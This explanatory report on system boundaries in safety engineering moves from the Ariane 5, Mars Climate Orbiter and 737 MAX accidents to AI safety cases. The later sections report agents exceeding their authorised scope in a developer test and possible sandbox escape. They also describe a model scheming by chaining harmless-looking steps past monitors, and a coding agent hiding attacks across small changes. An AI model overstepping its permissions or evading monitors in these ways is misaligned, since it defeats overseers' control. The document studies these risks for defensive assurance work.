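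The false assumption was that a value related to horizontal velocity would always fit in a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The alignment software converted this value from a 64-bit format, and a larger value would cause an error and stop the computer. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error, but they protected only four to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

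| Seconds from the ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The value exceeds the limit in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | The alignment software would have stopped by itself |

The active unit sent diagnostic data as it failed, and the rocket's main computer read this as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

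The backup inertial reference unit on Ariane 501 gave no protection because it ran the same software as the primary on the same flight. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably still working, but a design error affects both. The Inquiry Board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, and noted that the rule had caused two healthy units to be switched off.

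The project had two good chances to catch the mistake. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project also simulated complete flights on the ground using much of the real equipment, but replaced the guidance units with software models. In 1992 it had dropped its original plan to include the real units, partly because they would already have passed their own tests. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

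### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its path.

The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its solar array gradually sped them up, so the orbiter fired small thrusters from time to time to slow them down. Each firing also nudged the orbiter off its path. Software on the ground recorded the size of each nudge in a file for the navigators.

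The interface specification required the file to use newton-seconds, but the software wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigators had assumed that the file followed the specification, and their software read the value as 1 newton-second. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) names the use of the wrong units in the file as the root cause of the orbiter's loss.

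The assumption about Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data was false from the first file, unlike the Ariane 5 assumption, which became false only with the new rocket's trajectory. The resulting error grew larger than it would have if the orbiter had behaved as the navigators expected. They expected it to resemble an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar arrays were symmetrical. The orbiter's array was lopsided, so sunlight turned the spacecraft more. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and each firing added to the error.

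For the first four months, other faults made the files unusable. The navigators started using them in April 1999 and within a week could see that the files understated the nudges. They couldn't easily measure the error, because radio tracking measures speed along the line to Earth and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. The spacecraft was also calculating its own velocity changes, in the correct units, and sending them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. They tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of through the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

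The planned closest approach to Mars was 226 kilometres. In the week before arrival, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but had not prepared one and didn't attempt it. On September 23, 1999, the orbiter passed behind Mars and never regained contact. NASA later calculated that it had come within 57 kilometres of the surface.

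Four days after Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy, and two days later the mismatch in units was discovered. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, laboratory director Edward Stone called the mismatch a "simple error" that his organisation had been unable to recognise and correct.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 airliner with larger engines. The engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high **angle of attack**, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail.

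Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a faulty sensor gave an angle-of-attack reading that was far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An earlier form of MCAS on a military tanker used both, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

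Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, where MCAS could turn the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had based its system safety assessment on revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment.

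The assessment also relied on pilots. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it at once. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and manufacturers seem to have adopted those figures for design. MCAS turns the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, which gives:

| Case | Time | Movement |
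|---|---|---|
| Longest activation Boeing considered | 3 seconds | 0.81 degrees |
| One second to recognise and three to react | 4 seconds | 1.08 degrees |
| Full movement at low speed | About 9 seconds | 2.5 degrees |

The first row is a finding by Indonesian investigators, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). In the accidents, the first activation lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one, long enough to move the stabiliser roughly as far as one activation can. The Ethiopian captain first used the trim switches, which move the stabiliser back, about 12 seconds after the activation started and 3 seconds after it ended. The Lion Air crew also used them only after the movement had ended.

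If the pilots used the trim switches and the sensor still read high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew cut the stabiliser's electric power, as the emergency procedure required, but the nose was still trimmed down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Flight recorder data suggest the power was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

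Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so its analysis did not call for redundant sensors. It tested the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing left out the other warnings that a false sensor reading would set off. The captain's control column would shake, and alerts would report that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. The accident crews had to identify the real problem amid all these warnings.

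Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included MCAS at its maximum authority, and that it had repeated the evaluation after the 2016 change. But according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed.

Some Boeing staff had asked the right questions. In December 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and engineers discussed what a faulty sensor might do. One replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either accident. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had considered repeated activation and decided that pilots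 could manage it with familiar techniques. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which strongly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but these exchanges come from Boeing's records.

The aircraft in the first crash had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the stabiliser's power, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to maintenance staff but didn't mention the stabiliser, so the next crew knew nothing about it.

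Boeing's assumptions about pilots were widely shared. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators called them consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the pilot reaction times the FAA used. One of these, three seconds, dates from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event.

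### Which practices would have caught the mistakes

| Accident | In use, but missed the mistake | Would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Analysis of number conversions, tests of the unit, project reviews | A simulated Ariane 5 flight with the real unit |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Written interface specification | A test of the real file against the specification |
| 737 MAX | Hazard assessment, simulator tests, review of design changes | Analysis of the sensor and MCAS together, with every cockpit warning |

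In all three projects, someone had stated the assumption or made a decision that depended on it. Recording assumptions, as Defence Standard 00-056 and Goal Structuring Notation require, would therefore have helped only if someone had also checked the records against the new conditions.

On Ariane 5, a good specification might have been enough, as with the level crossing's speed limit under EN 50126. If the guidance unit's documents had stated the greatest horizontal velocity it could handle, a reviewer could have compared it with the planned trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted such declarations to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. But the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification, and they might have left it out of a better one too. The source code also did not include the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, which the board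 said had hidden the decision from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

Mars Climate Orbiter's specification required newton-seconds and the navigators expected newton-seconds, so a better specification would not have prevented the loss. Checking whether one side's guarantee implied the other's assumption would have found no mismatch on paper. An analyst filling in an interface matrix would probably have thought of a wrong unit, but might have dismissed it because the specification already covered it. Finding the error required looking at the numbers in the file, and NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. MIL-STD-882E's rule that every hazard needs an owner might have helped later, since the navigators knew from April that something was wrong and nobody was responsible for resolving it.

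The 737 MAX is a clear case of a boundary drawn in the wrong place. Under the rules for modified aircraft, Boeing had to analyse each change and the areas it affected. The analysis left out the angle-of-attack sensors because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they had a large effect on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that the rules also cover "areas affecting a change". An STPA control structure would have included the sensors because they provide feedback to MCAS. STPA would also have kept false activation of MCAS on the list of unsafe control actions, even though a pilot could override it. An analyst using STPA could still have assumed that pilots would react in four seconds, and only a realistic experiment could have tested that assumption.

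The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority as the first three safety issues in its review of the aircraft. An analyst who looked at the sensor, the software and the pilots as one system could have seen each issue in the design before the first crash.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

An investigator knows which assumption failed, but the engineers had to find it among many others. Before the Ariane flight, the horizontal value was one of seven suspect variables, and the programme's reviews dealt with thousands of potential failures. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board conceded that errors of this type are not easy to detect.

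Claims about what would have prevented an accident also differ in strength. The claim about Ariane 5 is strong because engineers later ran the missing test and it failed as predicted. For Mars Climate Orbiter, people found the error quickly once they talked to each other, which is good evidence, although the loss of the spacecraft had by then given them a reason to look for it. The claim about the 737 MAX is the weakest because pilots in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. They might have coped even with every warning sounding, and Boeing might then have kept its rating.

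These three accidents also can't show how well any practice works in general, because they are famous for ending badly. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never had this failure. Other projects have surely reused parts, skipped an end-to-end test or trusted an operator's reactions without an accident. To measure the value of end-to-end testing, for example, a researcher would need to compare how often projects failed with and without it, including projects that nobody investigated.

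Correcting the mistake that caused one accident doesn't protect a project from other mistakes. NASA wrote its report on the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter quickly so that the findings could help its sister craft, Mars Polar Lander, and recommended checking the lander's units throughout. NASA still lost the lander during its descent in December 1999. No data came back from the descent, but the most probable cause is a false landing signal produced when the lander's legs unfolded, which had nothing to do with units.

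### Reusing a component and redeploying a model

A hospital that moves its prescribing assistant to a new ward is in some ways repeating the decision to reuse Ariane 4's guidance unit on Ariane 5. Suppose the assistant has worked well for a year on general wards, where most patients have healthy kidneys, and the managers now want it on the kidney ward. If it tends to draft the usual dose of digoxin, that may have caused little trouble before but could be dangerous for most of the new patients. The assistant's good record, like Ariane 4's, comes from conditions that seldom tested the weakness. A second copy of the same model would also be a poor backup because it would probably make the same error, as Ariane 5's second unit did.

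The hospital's case differs from Ariane's in several ways, most of which put the hospital at a disadvantage. Ariane's engineers could have found the danger by comparing the largest value the software could hold with the largest the trajectory would produce. Nobody can give the hospital a similar limit for a general-purpose model. The guidance unit detected its own error and stopped, whereas a model used beyond what it does well may write a draft that looks as good as any other. Engineers reproduced the rocket software's failure by replaying the flight, but a hosted model may answer the same request differently the next day, or the provider may have replaced it.

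The first recommendation after the Ariane accident was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed during flight. A hospital that uses a model can't switch off the model's unneeded abilities in this way.

The hospital has one advantage over a rocket, which first goes through its whole trajectory on its first flight, because a ward can try the assistant without relying on it. For a month, doctors on the kidney ward could write every order by hand while the assistant drafted its own version where they couldn't see it, and a pharmacist could then compare the two. If the model's usual dose of digoxin is wrong for these patients, the hospital would probably find out before anyone received it.

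## Where the boundary falls around a general-purpose model

Ariane 5's guidance unit had one function, software that stayed the same throughout the flight, and fixed connections to the rest of the rocket, yet its engineers still misjudged what lay beyond its boundary. Drawing a boundary around a general-purpose model is harder because the model has no single function, its behavior varies with its configuration, its supplier can change it, and it may make new connections while it runs.

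### No single intended function

A system's purpose is usually a good guide to where its boundary lies, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and beat the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

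The developer of such a model can't write a complete list of its functions in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover its abilities afterwards. The list therefore comes from test results and can grow whenever somebody tries something new.

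Customers can supply the missing purpose, as the hospital does for its prescribing assistant. But the model keeps its other abilities, so the analysis must also cover uses the hospital never intended. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, frameworks for anticipating misuse of such systems are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Behaviour that depends on configuration

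ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, according to *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

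The difference lies in the **harness**, the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools the model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how the software manages its context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, scored 62.7% with the standard harness for about $26,000 and 99.9% with the adapted one for about $19,000.

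More than one version shows this effect. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that changing two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize published both figures for GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC-AGI-3 result matters for any argument that a model cannot do something dangerous, even though the benchmark does not test safety. A tester who used only the standard harness would have badly underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra. Such tests measure a model and a harness together, so their results apply to that combination. Memory and the handling of long conversations are also ordinary settings, which a customer might change to save money without thinking of safety.

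### A component that its supplier can change

Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with models that a supplier can update without the application owner's agreement or knowledge. New versions arrive quickly. OpenAI published its ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 29, 2026, and by November 17 it had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The supplier may also change the surrounding software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company was also updating the harness of Codex, its coding tool. A customer who used the model in Codex would receive two changes at about the same time and might struggle to tell which one had altered the results.

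Most of these changes improve the model, and a customer who refuses them all will eventually have an outdated one. But a change that improves the model on average can still make it worse at one task.

### Agents that open new interfaces

Engineers normally list a system's interfaces before it enters service. An **agent**, a model that chooses and carries out its own steps, can create new interfaces while it runs. Suppose a company lets a coding agent run programs and use the internet. The agent might write a script that sends data to an outside service, or find a password in a file and log in to another system. An interface matrix made beforehand would have had blank cells for both connections.

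OpenAI tested for behaviour of this kind after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their assigned scope. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the result comes from the developer's own test, and a zero on one set of tasks doesn't show that the model will stay within every boundary. The difference between the two models also shows how much a safety-relevant behaviour can change between versions.

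Barrett and colleagues cite evidence from OpenAI that AI systems may break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. An agent's interaction with its environment could then, in principle, become unbounded. They regard the recent incident as more a failure of security engineering than a new conceptual problem. That seems right for agents whose permissions someone can enforce from outside. Those agents still have a boundary, but staff have to maintain it during operation as well as define it at the design stage.

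### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, shows how much can depend on an undefined boundary. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Its users look for **defeaters**, or reasons an argument might fail, and aim to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

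Google DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its conclusion is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. Let *H* be severe harm, *S* be stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *A* be situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances. The argument then has two premises:

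*H* ⇒ (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

If both premises are true, *H* cannot happen, provided that *S* and *A* describe the same thing in each. Google DeepMind supported the second premise by testing the language model, but any harm would come from the whole system that its staff use. The reviewers found no system model (a description of the system's parts and how they interact), so they couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

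The reviewers built a system model of their own, with eleven components:

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | Person who sets the task; person who reviews the work |
| Orchestration | Agent software; prompt and context assembly; memory |
| Inference | Language model |
| Control and execution | Access control; tool gateway; safety monitors; logging; incident response |

According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests covered one of the eleven, the language model. The others might supply what it lacks. Prompts, stored memories and tool output can give a model information about where it is running and who is monitoring it, which adds to *A*. The agent software can link many harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file and changing a setting, into a sequence that no monitor flags, which adds to *S*. A model could therefore fail both tests on its own and still be part of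 a system with both abilities. The reviewers inferred this rather than observed it, but the ARC-AGI-3 results make it more plausible that surrounding software can matter this much.

The environment was just as unclear. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers also couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what oversight. They used severity, exposure and controllability, three factors from ISO 26262, to judge how rigorous the case should be. Severity was high by definition, controllability was uncertain, and exposure depended largely on what "internal" meant.

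Access can matter more than stealth. The reviewers cite two failures in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases suggest that the first premise is doubtful and that a description of the system needs to include its permissions.

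The case was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. It relied on the models lacking certain abilities, but the developer would be working to improve some of those abilities during that time, because situational awareness also makes an agent more useful.

Google DeepMind had little involvement in the review beyond clarifying its main claim beforehand and having a chance to comment on a draft, so it may have a system model that it didn't publish. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the case had supported a real decision or was a research exercise, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to one company.

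### Assuring the configured instance at RobotCorp

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues examined the same boundary from the customer's side. Barrett had led the April review, so the two studies are not independent. In a 12-week trial, a team of four, supported by two others, played the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, the fictional robotics company. RobotCorp's robots work beside people, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

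The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case as evidence about a bought component, but this failed for three reasons. The case relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. The reviewers had assumed that severe harm meant losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The case also had unresolved defeaters.

The team then changed the boundary. It limited the agent to product development and defined the assured instance by its model version, **scaffold** (RobotCorp's software around the model) and permissions. Checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots are also inside the boundary. The base model as supplied, the internet and the company's other departments are in the environment. The same model is on both sides of the boundary because RobotCorp makes claims about the instance it has configured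 but none about the model in general.

This choice lets RobotCorp identify exactly what its evidence applies to. If the version, scaffold or permissions change, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp revalidates the agent. The argument also doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals or how capable it is. The team assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the review process and can spread an attack over many small changes. The checks have to catch a stated proportion of such attacks. If they miss one, limits in the robot's hardware that the agent's code can't override should still prevent an injury.

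The main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The team divides this allowance between human malice, mistakes and scheming:

1/10,000 = 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has derived the target or shown that RobotCorp could meet it. Separate safety cases would have to cover malice and mistakes. The draft also assigns the whole scheming allowance to harm caused by the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to the company's own computers. The team acknowledges that it has not yet settled how to divide the allowance between the two.

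Nearly all the evidence for the new controls is still "to be gathered". The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls. One control searches the agent's whole history of changes for attacks spread over several of them. It has no standard precedent, so there is no experience from which to estimate how many of these attacks it would catch.

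An agent can become more capable as it accumulates context and grows familiar with the code and its reviewers. If its version, scaffold and permissions stay the same, nothing would trigger revalidation. Counting memory as part of the configured system would help only if somebody also checked the memory's contents, because they change with use.

The other gap is that the agent may cross the boundary into the safety work. If it helps write the tools that check its code, those tools may miss the same errors it does. The draft therefore excludes the agent from the safety case and the review process, but no mechanism enforces this policy yet.

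Treating the base model as part of the environment also leaves the company without information that only the provider has. Barrett and colleagues want providers to supply safety cases for their models as components, with conditions of use, known failure modes and test results tied to an identified configuration. Car and railway suppliers already do something similar for parts developed out of context, meaning without a specific system in mind.

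A narrower boundary can also make an argument look better than it is. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the case becomes coherent only by narrowing the system boundary. The RobotCorp team did narrow the use of the agent, but it also widened the system to include the development process and the robots, which gave it more ways to prevent harm.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

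The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays generality, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. According to Recital 97, such a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

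The Act gives different duties to the **provider**, which develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the **deployer**, which uses a system. It bans some AI practices and, among the systems it allows, sets the most demanding rules for those it classes as high-risk.

| Party | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Since August 2, 2025; by August 2, 2027 for models already on the market on that date |
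| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The same |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, design for human oversight and show conformity | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; August 2, 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs | The same as for the system's provider |

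The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to the dates in the table.

The line between model and system depends on purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. An organization that builds a system and puts it into service for its own use also counts as a provider, so a hospital that built a prescribing assistant could be both its provider and its deployer. Whether the assistant is high-risk would depend largely on how medical device law classifies it.

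*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that frontier AI blurs such roles, because some companies fill several of them and customers retrain models for new uses. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a long prompt or adding a tool doesn't count toward that threshold, although the ARC-AGI-3 results show that changes outside the weights can matter a great deal.

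Article 53 requires a model's provider to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum list, in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how it interacts with outside software. It does not include error rates for a particular use or a notice period for updates. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement in which component suppliers promise the necessary information and technical access. Once that rule applies, a hospital could use the agreement to ask for error rates and a notice period.

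The Act is therefore clearer about who is responsible for a system than about what the evidence must cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no standard way to list a system's dependencies or the responsibilities at its interfaces, and warns that this leaves blind spots where one company's product connects to another's.

### Does AI lack a stable boundary, or has nobody drawn one?

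Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, argue that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and that modern AI has none of these. They accept that older safety cases already deal with chance, human operators and gradual change, but in their view the uncertainty in modern AI arises in different places and at different times. Abilities appear after training, prompts and tools alter behaviour, and updates come from outside. Lee and colleagues propose that teams keep safety cases but revise them continually, with claims that state the context and the limits of control.

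*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, puts more of the responsibility on the people who write safety cases for AI. In established practice, safety management always begins by defining the scope of the system and its context, and continues until the system is retired. Many writers of AI safety cases instead start when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. The researchers contrast this with aviation, where engineers rely on careful decisions throughout development as well as on test aircraft not crashing. They concede that many quantitative methods may be hard to apply to frontier AI, and that formal mathematical verification probably won't work for large general-purpose networks.

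Both groups want safety cases that cover a system throughout its life. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems inherently lack a boundary or whether nobody has defined one.

The Google DeepMind review supports the York researchers' position on this point. Six outsiders working part-time produced a usable list of components without looking inside the model, so nothing about AI prevented the developer from publishing one. RobotCorp's rule for revalidation is also ordinary configuration control, which engineers have long applied to other parts that can change.

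Lee and colleagues have the better argument about agents with memory and wide permissions. RobotCorp's team followed established practice closely and still couldn't rule out that abilities might grow without any change to the recorded configuration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* doesn't resolve this problem either. Its worked example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which can't be tested until someone specifies the system and its uses.

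*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly classes the failure to consider foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming in applying existing methods, and the problem of drawing boundaries around modular, reused systems as a challenge to the methods themselves. In practice, whether existing methods are enough probably depends on how much freedom the model has. Engineers can state and check the boundary of a drafting tool with fixed steps and a pinned version, but an agent that chooses its own tools and remembers its past work may come to act in ways that the system description in its safety case doesn't cover.
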